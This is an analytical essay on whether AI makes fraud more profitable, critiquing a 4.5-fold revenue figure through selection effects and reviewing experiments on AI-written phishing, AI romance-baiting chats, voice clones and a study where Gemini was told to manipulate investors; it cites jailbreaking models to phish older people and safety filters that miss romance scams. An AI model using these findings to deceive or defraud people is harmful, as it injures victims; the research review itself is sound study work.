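*Weaponized AI* comes closest to describing autonomous fraud with a spam service that, according to its seller, runs whole email campaigns by itself. Group-IB examined an early version of the interface but does not present the autonomy as its own finding. Sending and adapting messages was already the easiest part of a scam to automate before AI. The expensive part is the long conversation that follows, where Group-IB found people working with AI assistance. It expects AI to amplify human attackers rather than replace them.

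Interpol's innovation chief, Toshinobu Yasuhira, took a similar view early in the year. In Arab News' *Interpol backroom warriors fight cyber criminals ‘weaponizing’ AI*, he described deepfakes as a growing concern now and AI acting beyond human control as a future one. He wondered whether police should arrest the programmer, the user or the AI itself in such a case.

None of this evidence documents a fraud that an agent ran alone from choosing the victim to collecting the money, which is a reason to doubt Interpol's description of March 2026. But the evidence all dates from the first months of 2026, and agents have become much more capable since then, so it doesn't show what criminals can do by the end of the year.

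Later in 2026, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was linked to more than half of cybercrime in Africa. This claim is about how common AI has become in cybercrime, which includes much more than fraud. "Linked" could cover both a criminal who translates one email with a chatbot and one who hands a whole campaign over to an agent.

### What criminals pay for

Criminals' spending on AI tools gives some support to the earnings argument, independent of Chainalysis's comparison. A gang that pays several thousand dollars for face-swap software presumably expects to earn more than it costs, and sellers who charge by subscription need customers to renew. Group-IB reports that one seller of live face-swap tools, whose main customers are large scam enterprises, has more than 11,000 subscribers on its Telegram channel.

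Group-IB also counted the usernames behind posts about deepfakes and identity checks on criminal forums. It found 7 in 2022, 15 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 53 by September 2025, and projected 76 for the full year. General talk about AI on these forums had levelled off. There were about 24,000 new threads with AI terms in their titles in both 2023 and 2025, so all of the 371 per cent growth since 2019 that Group-IB advertises had happened by 2023. One would expect this pattern if criminals had moved from being curious about AI to doing business with it.

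This evidence is indirect. Subscribers to a channel may not be buyers, buyers may be wasting their money, and a few dozen usernames is a small market. Group-IB is also not fully independent of Interpol. The two work together, and Group-IB's press release quotes its adviser Craig Jones, a former Interpol director of cybercrime. Still, the spending makes it hard to believe that AI doesn't help its buyers at all.

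### More speed and scale, same crimes

Interpol's cybercrime director, Neal Jetton, has described the effect of AI more modestly than Interpol's assessment does. He said in June 2026 that AI "is not necessarily creating brand new crime types" but is increasing the scale, scope and efficiency of existing ones (CNA, *AI supercharging online scams across Asia, warns Interpol's cybercrime chief*, 2026).

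Bjørn Watne, Interpol's chief information security officer, made the same argument to CNBC on 1 October 2026. According to the Thai news site RYT9's *อินเตอร์โพลเตือน AI ทำให้ภัยคุกคามไซเบอร์รุนแรงขึ้น*, Watne said AI mainly adds speed and scale to techniques criminals already had, and is not a revolution. AI lets scammers pursue several victims at once. Better translation and better false identities make it harder to tell a real message from a fake one.

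This is still the argument about reach and persuasion, without the claim that anything fundamentally new is happening. It is also compatible with a large difference in earnings. The gang in the example that contacts 3,000 people instead of 1,000 triples its revenue through the additional contacts alone, while committing the same crime.

Watne's modest view is harder to reconcile with agents that run entire fraud schemes. Watne did express particular concern about agentic AI, but RYT9 reports a concern about mistakes rather than fraud. An AI that acts on a user's behalf can make mistakes with physical consequences, for example when it controls a car.

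## The case that the figure shows who buys AI, not what AI does

AI-linked operations take in 4.5 times as much as unlinked ones, but AI may not be the reason, even if it helps fraudsters. The gangs chose for themselves whether to use AI tools, whereas an experimenter would have assigned the tools to some gangs and not others. If large, professional gangs are more likely to buy AI, and would earn more than small gangs anyway, AI-linked operations would take in more even if the tools did nothing.

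Statisticians call this a selection effect, a difference between two groups that comes from who is in them, not from what happened to them. Companies with a private jet earn more on average than companies without one because rich companies buy jets. Chainalysis's comparison can't show that a fraudster who switched to AI would earn 4.5 times as much unless the gangs in the two groups were otherwise alike. Readers will naturally assume that switching has this effect when Interpol compares AI-enhanced fraud with "traditional methods".

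There are good reasons to think that larger and longer-running scam operations are more likely to buy AI. A gang with fifty people talking to victims gets more use out of face-swap software than one person working alone, and it can spare someone to set the software up. Group-IB's report that one face-swap seller mainly serves large scam enterprises supports this. An operation that runs for three years also has more chances to pay an AI vendor at least once than one that shuts down after three weeks, and more time to collect money.

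Price is a weaker reason, because even a small gang could afford the tools. One vendor on the marketplace Huione advertised an AI "face-changing" service for USD 200, according to Chainalysis. Something else would have to keep small gangs from buying, such as not knowing the sellers, not reading Chinese or having too few victims to justify the effort. But low prices also limit what we can infer from criminals' willingness to pay. For a gang that takes in USD 5 million, a USD 200 purchase pays for itself if it raises revenue by 0.004 per cent.

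Very large frauds don't need AI either. London police recovered more than 61,000 bitcoin from the organiser of an investment fraud that took money from over 128,000 people in China between 2014 and 2017, years before scammers could buy today's AI tools. In a more recent case described by Asia Times, Brooklyn prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old of working with others to take nearly USD 16 million by posing as customer service staff of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. That is five times the average for AI-linked operations. The scheme allegedly relied on customer data from a bribed insider, and Asia Times doesn't mention any use of AI. A gang that can get such data is probably also more likely to buy AI, and the data would raise its income whether or not it did.

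### An example in which AI has no effect

Suppose large gangs earn USD 5 million each and small gangs USD 0.5 million, whatever tools they use. Suppose also that large gangs make up 60 per cent of gangs that buy AI but 4.9 per cent of gangs that don't.

| | AI buyers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Large gangs (USD 5 million each) | 60% | 4.9% |
| Small gangs (USD 0.5 million each) | 40% | 95.1% |
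| Mean revenue | USD 3.2 million | USD 0.72 million |

The means in the example almost exactly match Chainalysis's USD 3.2 million and USD 719,000, and their ratio is 4.4, even though every gang would earn just as much without its software.

The example works only if large gangs are much more likely than small ones to buy AI. If there are 100 buyers and 1,000 others, 60 of the 109 large gangs bought AI (55 per cent), compared with 40 of the 991 small ones (4 per cent). It is reasonable to doubt that buying habits differ so much, but a smaller difference is enough if revenues are more unequal. If large gangs have revenue of USD 20 million and small ones USD 0.3 million, large gangs need to make up only about 15 per cent of the buyers and 2 per cent of the rest. They would then be about five times as likely as small gangs to buy AI, instead of almost 14 times.

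The ratio doesn't even show that AI helps scammers. In the first example, if the tools cut every buyer's revenue by a tenth, the buyers would still average USD 3.2 million as long as 68 per cent of them were large gangs. There is no reason to think that AI lowers scammers' revenue, but the comparison can't rule it out.

### What phishing kits and bulk accounts suggest

Burns Koven gave ratios of 688 for phishing kits and 238 for bulk social media accounts. If the tools caused these ratios, the ratios and the 4.5 all measure revenue, and the effects multiply, then a gang that bought a kit, accounts and AI would earn more than 700,000 times as much as a gang with none of them. A scam that took USD 10,000 without the tools would take over USD 7 billion with them, more than two fifths of what Chainalysis estimates all cryptocurrency scams took in 2025.

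Chainalysis doesn't multiply the ratios together, and nobody would believe the result if it did, which supports the reading that the ratios mostly reflect who the customers are. The prices also support it, because hardly any scammer would go without a cheap kit that really multiplied revenue by 688. The same argument applies less strongly to AI. If software costing a few hundred dollars turned a USD 719,000 operation into a USD 3.2 million one, it would be odd if many gangs hadn't bought it, unless they got their AI somewhere else.

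A phishing kit also supplies only part of what a large scam needs. The network around one kit, Lighthouse, had separate groups that wrote the software, supplied lists of potential victims, sent texts in bulk and turned stolen data into money. A kit can't send the texts that bring people to its fake website, so a gang that receives far more payments than a regular scammer has probably bought those other services too.

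The same gangs probably often buy several kinds of tools. Burns Koven describes scammers who buy social media profiles in bulk and also use phishing kits. If such gangs also buy AI, part of the 4.5 figure is due to the kits, profiles and victim lists rather than AI.

Selection can produce a ratio of any size, so it could explain the 4.5 figure even though 4.5 is much smaller than 688. The AI ratio may be lower because small gangs buy AI more often than they buy kits, or because Chainalysis used a different baseline. Chainalysis doesn't define the "regular scams" it used as the baseline for the larger ratios, and they may not be the same as the unlinked operations it used for the AI ratio.

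### AI users in the unlinked group

Some unlinked operations pay for AI in ways that Chainalysis can't see. This makes the published ratio too low if those operations earn about as much as AI-linked ones, but it can make the ratio too high if they are mostly small gangs.

Suppose that in the no-effect example, with its 100 buyers and 1,000 others, 500 of the small gangs among the others pay for a chatbot by credit card. Counting them as AI users gives 600 users with a mean of USD 0.95 million and 500 non-users with a mean of USD 0.94 million, so the ratio drops from 4.4 to 1.01. Large gangs in this example are more likely to buy AI with cryptocurrency, but they are about as likely as small gangs to use it.

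The direction of the error therefore depends on who the hidden users are. Anyone with a bank card can subscribe to a consumer chatbot, which suggests that many hidden users are small operators. But large gangs that buy from vendors outside China are hidden too.

Chainalysis reported in May 2025 that 60 per cent of the money sent to known scam wallets went to scammers using AI. This is some evidence that there are high-earning AI users among the operations that the January comparison treats as unlinked. The Defiant lists phishing bots, fake trading platforms and impersonation among the uses of AI, alongside deepfakes and voice cloning. If Chainalysis counted every scammer it knew to use AI in one of these ways, and not only those who had paid an AI vendor, part of the 60 per cent probably went to unlinked operations. The ratio between users and non-users could then be higher than 4.5. That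 wouldn't show that AI has a larger effect, because even with every operation in the right group, the ratio would partly reflect which scammers choose to use AI.

### Concentrated revenue and the critique of cybercrime estimates

One very large scam can change the ratio greatly in either direction. Smart Business Corp, a ten-year-old Ponzi scheme aimed at Spanish-speaking countries, had received USD 1.5 billion in cryptocurrency when Chainalysis published its 2025 crime report. Chainalysis doesn't say whether the scheme ever paid an AI vendor. If it is one of 1,000 AI-linked operations, removing it lowers their mean from USD 3.2 million to USD 1.7 million, and the ratio falls to 2.4. If it is one of 5,000 unlinked operations, removing it lowers their mean to about USD 419,000, and the ratio rises to 7.6.

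Two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley (2011), described this kind of fragility in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, a well-known critique of loss estimates scaled up from survey samples. They found that one or two answers often supplied most of the total. In a 2006 identity theft survey of almost 5,000 people, the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two respondents' answers that would have added USD 37.3 billion and tripled the estimate. Errors also tend to push such estimates up, because people can exaggerate a loss by any amount but can't report one below zero.

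Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring surveys that don't disclose their method and estimates published without a median or another measure of concentration. They treat a high ratio of mean to median as a warning sign. The ratio is about 4 for household wealth in the United States and was 9.7 for losses in one set of complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The 4.5 figure does badly by these standards because Chainalysis publishes neither the number of operations nor the median revenue per operation, though it does give medians for daily revenue.

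Part of the critique doesn't apply to blockchain data, which records exact amounts and doesn't rely on anyone remembering or admitting to a payment. But an analyst can still assign payments to the wrong owner, and that error has no natural upper limit either. In *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023) started from four addresses that earlier researchers had attributed to the ransomware CryptoLocker. Their revenue estimates ranged from USD 15,000 to USD 26 billion, depending on the method. The method behind the highest estimate failed to separate the criminals' addresses from those of an online service's other customers. Chainalysis specialises in telling such addresses apart, so it is unlikely to make a mistake of that size.

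Missing addresses are a more realistic concern. Gomez and colleagues also studied DeadBolt, ransomware that locks storage devices. They estimated its revenue at USD 63,000 from the addresses they found through two internet scanning services, and at USD 2.47 million, 39 times as much, once they could find nearly all the payments. Chainalysis presumably has better coverage than two scanning services. Still, if it has identified even a moderately larger share of the addresses used by AI-linked operations than of those used by unlinked ones, that could account for part of a 4.5-fold gap.

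The way analysts group addresses can also make AI buyers look large. When one payment draws on several Bitcoin addresses, analysts usually infer that the addresses share an owner, because the sender needs the private key to each. Gomez and colleagues point out that this can merge separate campaigns run by the same criminals. Chainalysis's crime report describes a romance baiting scam and a fake job site that sent money to the same wallets, and the security company Proofpoint is highly confident that the same people ran both. A gang that runs five scams of average size and buys AI once could therefore be counted as one AI-linked operation with five times the average revenue.

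This error can also run in the opposite direction. The method found no additional addresses for 40 per cent of the 141 criminal groups that Gomez and colleagues studied, probably because the groups were avoiding it. If the professional gangs that buy AI are better at hiding their addresses, Chainalysis may be underestimating their income.

Florêncio and Herley cite a warning by other researchers that security vendors and police forces both have an interest in over-reporting or under-reporting cybercrime. The warning applies to both Chainalysis and Interpol. Burns Koven, speaking for Chainalysis, asked Congress to have regulators encourage fraud-prevention technology such as the company's own Alterya. Such interests may help explain why the 4.5 figure became a headline. But Chainalysis also published two things its critics need, the daily medians and the admission about ordinary payment channels.

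### Two replies

The 9.3-fold gap in daily medians is the best evidence against the objection about outliers, and measuring revenue per day removes the direct advantage of operations that ran longer. But selection could still produce a gap this large. In the example with gangs that earn USD 5 million and USD 0.5 million, most buyers are large and most non-buyers are small, so the typical buyer earns ten times as much as the typical non-buyer. If all the gangs run for equally long, the ratio of daily medians is also 10, close to the published 9.3, even though AI has no effect.

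The medians do rule out that a few very large gangs explain the whole difference. In the example with gangs of USD 20 million and USD 0.3 million, most gangs in both groups are small, so the medians would be equal. The published medians differ, so typical buyers must differ from typical non-buyers, either because they already did before buying AI or because buying it changed them.

The nine-fold gap in average daily transfers fits the no-effect example less well. If those averages are means, large gangs in that example would need about 50 times as many transfers per day as small ones while earning only ten times as much in total. This could happen if their payments were smaller or they operated for less time, but that is an extra assumption.

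The second reply is that selection and a real effect of AI can coexist. Suppose AI doubles the revenue of any gang that buys it. Only 24 per cent of the buyers then need to be large gangs for the buyers' mean revenue to reach USD 3.2 million. Without AI, the same buyers would have averaged USD 1.6 million, already 2.2 times as much as everyone else. Multiplying this factor of 2.2 from selection by the factor of 2 from AI gives the 4.4.

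A gang's size may also be partly a result of AI. A gang that started small, bought AI and grew would now look like a large gang that happened to buy AI. If we assumed it had always been large, we would attribute AI's effect to its size. The evidence that AI saves scammers work makes a mixture of selection and a real effect more plausible than either alone, but many different mixtures would produce the published ratio.

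### Tests that would separate the two readings

Chainalysis could better judge whether AI causes the gap by tracking the same gangs' earnings before and after they first paid an AI vendor. If it does, buyers should earn about as much as similar gangs before the purchase and more afterwards. If selection causes the gap, buyers should already earn more before the purchase.

The blockchain dates every payment, so the data for a before-and-after comparison exist. In one case from the 2025 crime report, a buyer paid an AI vendor on 22 October and first received money from a romance baiting scam on 25 October. Chainalysis takes this as a sign of how quickly scammers put AI to use, but romance baiting can take months, so the gang had probably been working on that victim before it had the software. The case also allows no before-and-after comparison, because Chainalysis knew of no earlier scam income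 for the buyer.

A before-and-after comparison also needs a control group of gangs that didn't buy AI. Romance baiting scams overall received nearly 210 per cent more deposits in 2024 than in 2023, so a gang that bought AI in the middle of 2024 might have grown anyway. If buyers went from 10 transfers a day to 30, while similar gangs without AI went from 10 to 25, at most five of the buyers' 20 extra transfers would be due to AI. Even those five could have another cause if the buyers chose AI because they were already expanding, so the analyst would also have to check that both groups had been growing at the same rate beforehand.

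For operations with no useful history, Chainalysis could compare AI-linked and unlinked operations of the same type, because types of scam differ greatly in how much they earn. High-yield investment schemes took half of all scam revenue in 2024 and romance baiting a third, while fake job offers took less than 1 per cent. Chainalysis should also match operations by the number of their addresses it has identified and by their size before the AI purchase, since matching on later size could hide growth that AI caused.

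Researchers could also compare AI buyers with gangs that bought something else from the same marketplaces. Chainalysis already sorts Huione's technology vendors into sellers of AI, data, web infrastructure and social media services, and it counted at least USD 375.9 million in payments to them in 2024. If gangs that bought only web hosting also earned about 4.5 times as much as gangs with no visible purchases, there would be little reason to credit AI. Selection would be a much less convincing explanation if AI buyers earned far more than otherwise similar hosting buyers.

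The disruption of Huione in 2025, when Telegram removed some of its accounts and the US Treasury's financial crimes unit cut it off from the American financial system, is a weak test of whether AI raises fraud revenue. If it does, gangs that lost access to AI should have seen their revenue fall towards that of gangs without it. But the sellers mostly carried on elsewhere, and software that a gang had already bought may have kept working. The disruption also affected money laundering and other services, so a fall in revenue wouldn't be evidence about AI in particular. The test would work better for gangs whose AI vendor disappeared while their other suppliers stayed in business.

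Chinese New Year might offer a cleaner test. Chainalysis found that daily activity in romance baiting scams drops noticeably during the seven-day holiday, even after adjusting for trend and season, presumably because many scammers stop working. If AI can keep conversations going without staff, AI-linked operations should lose a smaller share of their revenue that week than unlinked ones. An analyst would have to compare operations in the same region, though, because customers of Chinese AI vendors are probably more likely to have Chinese staff who take the holiday.

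## Whether AI makes deception more convincing

Experiments can avoid the selection effect in Chainalysis's comparison. If researchers randomly choose who receives an AI-written message, the groups should be alike except for the message, so a large difference in their responses is an effect of the message. Researchers have run such experiments on phishing emails (which pose as a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link or reveal a password) and on investment advice, and have compared AI with people as chat partners. They can't ethically steal from participants, so they measure something that normally comes before a loss, such as a click.

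### AI-written phishing emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people in and around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each person then got one of four kinds of email, at random:

- The control group got an ordinary scam email, which the researchers had adapted from spam until email programs stopped blocking it. Only 12 per cent clicked the link.
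- A second group got an email by human experts, inviting students of any subject to join a research project. Everyone received the same text, and 54 per cent clicked.
- For a third group, GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a personal email based on it. Again, 54 per cent clicked.
- The last group got AI emails that a person could correct before they went out, and 56 per cent clicked.

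AI only matched the experts. A fraudster who used to send ordinary spam would get far more clicks with AI, but one who already wrote as well as the experts would get about the same number per email. The AI emails contained personal details that the experts' email lacked. Asked afterwards why they had trusted the email, about 40 per cent of people in the AI groups mentioned the personalisation, compared with about 20 per cent in the experts' group.

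Each group had only about 25 members, so the true click rate for the fully automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 72 per cent. The trial could therefore have missed a considerable difference between AI and the experts in either direction.

The click rates of 54 and 12 per cent in Heiding's trial differ by a factor of 4.5, the same as Interpol's figure. This is a coincidence, since Chainalysis compared revenue and Heiding compared clicks, but it makes the trial easy to mistake for confirmation. The experts' email also did 4.5 times as well as the spam, so the ratio measures the difference between a good phishing email and a bad one. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI phishing, omits the experts' result. It cites an industry report for click rates of up to 54 per cent in "AI-enabled phishing operations" and roughly 12 per cent in traditional campaigns. If those numbers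 come from Heiding's trial, as the exact match suggests, someone has presented the results of an experiment on 101 volunteers as click rates from real criminal campaigns.

Heiding had tested GPT-4 on 112 people a year earlier, in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023). *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of that trial: up to 44 per cent clicked on the AI's emails and up to 79 per cent on emails that people had written using psychological techniques. Between the two trials, the AI's click rate rose by 10 percentage points and the rate for human-written emails fell by 25, so most of the gap closed because the human-written emails did worse. The emails and recipients were also different, so the results don't show that AI caught up with human experts within a year.

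A journal published the 2024 trial in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), with the same click rates. A reference dated 2026 may therefore describe models from 2024.

### Trials on staff at work

Czybik and colleagues tested a much larger group, the 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. They used small versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Phi, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. For staff with information about them online, the software searched the web and wrote a personal email. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing did the same by hand for 100 randomly chosen staff, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Other staff all got the same generic email.

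| Kind of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |

In this trial, the human expert was more than twice as convincing as the AI, a difference too large to be chance even with only 100 emails. Both had the same kind of information, whereas in Heiding's trial the AI had more personal information than the experts used and still only matched them. The choice of model also matters. Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a lower limit for AI, and in a small side test ChatGPT produced better profiles of the recipients than their own models had.

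They also report that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate of generic emails. That comparison also has a small selection effect, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no information about them online, who may use email differently from the rest. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 staff who did have information online. On average, about 7 per cent of them clicked on the AI's generic email and about 5 per cent on the human-written one. Compared with those rates, AI personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.

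The AI still got far more clicks in total, 330 to the human expert's 24, because it wrote 33 times as many emails. It took about 45 seconds per email, so in the nearly 12 hours the expert spent on 100 emails, it could have written more than 900 and, at its actual click rate, got more than 90 clicks. So AI can increase the number of victims even when it is less persuasive than the person it replaces.

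Earlier workplace trials, which sent the same text to many people, found AI roughly level with human writers or somewhat ahead. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (Bethany and colleagues, 2024) found that AI's emails were as effective as those written by professional communications staff at a large educational organisation, and in some cases more so. *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) tested employees of real organisations. According to a summary by Czybik and colleagues, more than 30 per cent clicked in some cases, particularly at smaller companies, and AI emails sometimes did better than traditional ones. None of these trials suggests an advantage close to 4.5-fold over competent human writing.

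### Does more personal information help?

Interpol argues that AI makes fraud more persuasive, partly through personal details. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) provides some support for this. Participants rated 35 AI-written emails and tended to find the more personal ones less suspicious. Seven of the ten emails rated most suspicious had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten rated least suspicious. However, the participants were thinking about phishing at the time, and someone hurrying through an inbox may react differently.

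In the university trial, having more information about the targets didn't make the AI's emails more convincing. More than 12 per cent of staff with little or a moderate amount of information online clicked, compared with about 6 per cent of those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased it and strayed from it, which made the emails vaguer. People with a large public profile may also be more careful, although the results for the generic emails didn't clearly show this. Collecting more data on victims therefore doesn't necessarily make a gang more convincing.

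### Older adults

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent up to three AI-written phishing emails each to 108 older volunteers in California, recruited through a seniors' community and a computer club. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked on one, which is about one click for every 22 emails.

Volunteers clicked on 8 of the 91 emails written by Meta's AI, 3 of the 83 by xAI's Grok, and 1 of the 22 by Anthropic's Claude. They clicked on none of the 73 by DeepSeek and OpenAI models. The models wrote about different topics, however, so the differences could be due to the topic rather than the model. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

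The trial shows that AI can write emails that deceive some older people, as human fraudsters have done for decades. It can't show whether AI does this better, because no group received emails written by people. The difference between its 11 per cent and the 2024 trial's 54 per cent also doesn't show that older people are harder to fool, because the 2024 emails drew on research into each recipient.

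### AI in romance baiting

Romance baiting persuades victims over weeks of conversation rather than in a single email. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines AI's role in these scams through interviews with 145 insiders who had worked in scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors, and with five victims. The interviews included questions about AI from late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies based on the conversation so far. At least three quarters of the 34 also described the use of fake faces or voices, for example in short video calls to "prove" that an invented person was real.

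The researchers found their 34 interviewees through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, so they are not a random sample of scammers. Still, their answers make it likely that many of the operations that Chainalysis did not link to AI also use it.

No insider described an AI that built up a victim's trust on its own. To find out whether one could, Gressel and colleagues had volunteers chat on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners. The volunteers believed that both were human, but one was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training in scammers' methods. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

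Of the 22 volunteers who finished, 46 per cent installed the AI's app and 18 per cent installed the human's. They also gave the AI higher scores for trust, mainly because they felt a stronger emotional connection with it. The AI's lead on reliability was small enough to be chance. Some volunteers suspected at times that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them were reassured. An apology was enough to reassure a volunteer whose name the AI had forgotten.

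This is the best evidence that AI can be more persuasive than a person in the kind of conversation scammers have. But the percentages represent 10 people and 4 people. How strong the evidence is depends on how many people installed both apps. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 100 if all four who said yes to the human also said yes to the AI, but about 18 times in 100 if none of them did, which is too often to rule chance out.

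The requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, and some people would prefer one app to the other. The human partners had no desperate need to succeed, whereas workers in scam centres have months of practice and face violence if they miss their targets. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better than the human partners in the study.

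The AI may have succeeded partly because it was so attentive. The volunteers sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages, and described it as a good listener who was always interested and positive. A person with other things to do can't easily keep that up, and a scammer with dozens of victims has even less time for each. If so, AI's advantage over real scammers could be larger than the experiment suggests, although their experience and training could make it smaller. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment didn't test the hardest part of a scammer's work, which is getting a stranger to reply at all.

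Gressel and colleagues also tested whether automatic filters recognise romance baiting, using 250 invented conversations. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged nearly 98 per cent of a similar set of tax scams, but it and two other filters correctly identified none of the romance-baiting conversations, because friendly messages contain nothing to trigger them. A person's friendly messages would presumably get past the same filters, so the weakness has more to do with this type of fraud than with AI. The result therefore gives little support to Interpol's claim that AI has made traditional detection largely ineffective.

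### Investment advice and real money

An experiment by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, comes closest to measuring what people do with their own money. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of them took part in an investment task. They divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, either talked to the AI or read a set of cards, and then divided the sum again. Both the AI and the cards favoured one of the funds. The participants could then keep a small bonus, worth USD 1 in the American version, or stake it on their chosen strategy.

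The researchers told the AI in one group to use manipulative tactics. In another they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

| Outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI told not to deceive | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the recommended fund, among people who had preferred the other | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Staked some of the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |

The AI had a much larger effect on what people did with imaginary money than with real money. It nearly doubled the share of people who switched funds, but raised the share who staked their real bonus by only about a fifth. Even that smaller increase is weak evidence that people followed the AI's advice, because they staked the bonus on their own final strategy, which could be the opposite of what the AI had recommended. The conversation may instead have made them more confident in whatever they had decided.

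In two other tasks, people could give up part of a bonus for a political cause or a food supplement, and the AI made no clear difference to how many did. Telling the AI to manipulate people didn't significantly increase spending in any of the three tasks. In the political task, where the researchers counted manipulative tactics, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. This may not carry over to impersonation fraud, since a parent who believes a child is in danger is in a very different state from someone discussing public policy.

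The participants also knew they were talking to an AI, and no group talked to a human adviser. Part of the effect could therefore come from having a conversation at all, which a human fraudster can offer too. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite studies by Hackenburg and by Schoenegger in which AI was more persuasive than political consultants or people with a financial incentive to persuade. These studies and the romance-baiting experiment give reason to expect that AI can be more convincing in conversation than at least some human fraudsters.

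### Cloned voices and deepfakes

Most experiments on artificial voices test whether listeners can recognise them. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, tested clones made with a commercial service from ElevenLabs and reached the conclusion in its title. Farid co-founded a company that detects AI-generated content, but researchers without that interest have found similar results. A review of AI forgery, *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), concludes that even trained people are barely better than chance at detecting short cloned clips.

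*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell AI voices from human ones in the opening seconds of scam calls. Two AI voices from Play.ht and two human speakers read the same four texts, once calmly and once urgently, which gave 16 clips. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than chance. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the AI clips contained, and they were often fairly confident when they were wrong.

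These results don't show that AI callers are more persuasive than human ones. If people can't tell the two apart, an ordinary AI voice should be about as convincing as a human caller reading the same text. The fraudster gains because software can make more calls. Bhatti and colleagues describe an experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues in which an automated phone system got sensitive information from a substantial share of the people it talked to.

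Cloning a particular person's voice is different from using a generic one, because it gives most fraudsters an ability they never had. A human caller can rarely imitate a victim's daughter or employer well enough. Bhatti and colleagues didn't test this, since their experiment used generic voices. Studies that do use clones show that listeners can be fooled about the voice, but a fooled listener doesn't necessarily pay. Tu and colleagues, whom Bhatti and colleagues cite, found that people often go along with scam calls even though they are suspicious. Others must believe the voice but call back on another number before sending money.

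Bhatti and colleagues cite an analysis of 56 studies, which concluded that people's ability to spot deepfakes is inconsistent and often too poor to rely on. Unlike the experiments, the Hong Kong video call ended in an actual loss of USD 25 million, but there was no comparison group. The Singapore firm in Interpol's assessment sent a larger sum after receiving only a fake supplier's email.

### From clicks to payments

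For AI to make fraud more profitable by being more convincing, it has to make more of the people contacted pay, or make them pay more. The experiments measured earlier steps:

| Experiment | What people did | AI compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Clicked a link | An ordinary scam email | 4.5 |
| Heiding and colleagues | Clicked a link | An email by human experts | 1.0 |
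| Czybik and colleagues | Clicked a link | Emails personalised by an expert | 0.4 |
| Gressel and colleagues | Installed a harmless app | A person with six hours of training | 2.5 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Staked a small bonus | Printed arguments on cards | 1.2 |

The ratio depends heavily on what the AI replaces. AI can greatly help someone who writes clumsy emails in a foreign language but offers a skilled writer little or nothing. Large professional gangs, which are probably the most likely to buy AI, already have scripts, training and experienced staff. AI may therefore make each of their messages more persuasive by a smaller margin than it would a beginner's, even if they gain a great deal from sending more messages. All of these ratios could be higher with current models, since the newest model in the table, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from 2025.

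Payments also may not rise in proportion to clicks. Suppose 40 of 1,000 people click on an ordinary email and 10 of them pay, while a better email gets 100 clicks. If the additional 60 people are just as likely to pay, there will be 25 victims, or 2.5 times as many. But they may be warier and notice the fraud at the next step. If only 3 of the 60 pay, there will be 13 victims, or 1.3 times as many. Banks can also stop some of the payments. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on one of Heiding and Lermen's emails told them about a recent real scam in which only the bank's refusal had prevented a loss.

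The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that in romance baiting, senior staff take over once a victim trusts the scammer, and they get the money from the victim. AI that wins trust faster would send these specialists more victims, possibly more than they could handle. The gang could then pick the richest, so each victim would pay more on average even though the specialists had become no more persuasive.

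## Whether AI raises profit as well as revenue

The 4.5 figure is a ratio of revenues. The ratio of profits would be the same if scams with and without links to AI kept the same share of their revenue as profit, but there is no particular reason to expect that, because AI changes a scam's costs as well as its revenue.

### A model of a scam's profit

A simple model shows which costs matter:

Profit = N·q·p·V·(1 − L) − N·c − N·q·h − F

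The first term is the money the gang keeps from its victims. The other three are the cost of contacting people, the cost of talking to those who reply, and the costs that don't depend on the number of people.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| N | People the gang contacts | 100,000 |
| q | Share of them who reply | 1% |
| p | Share of those who reply who then pay | 2% |
| V | Average payment | USD 2,764 |
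| L | Share of revenue lost to laundering | 20% |
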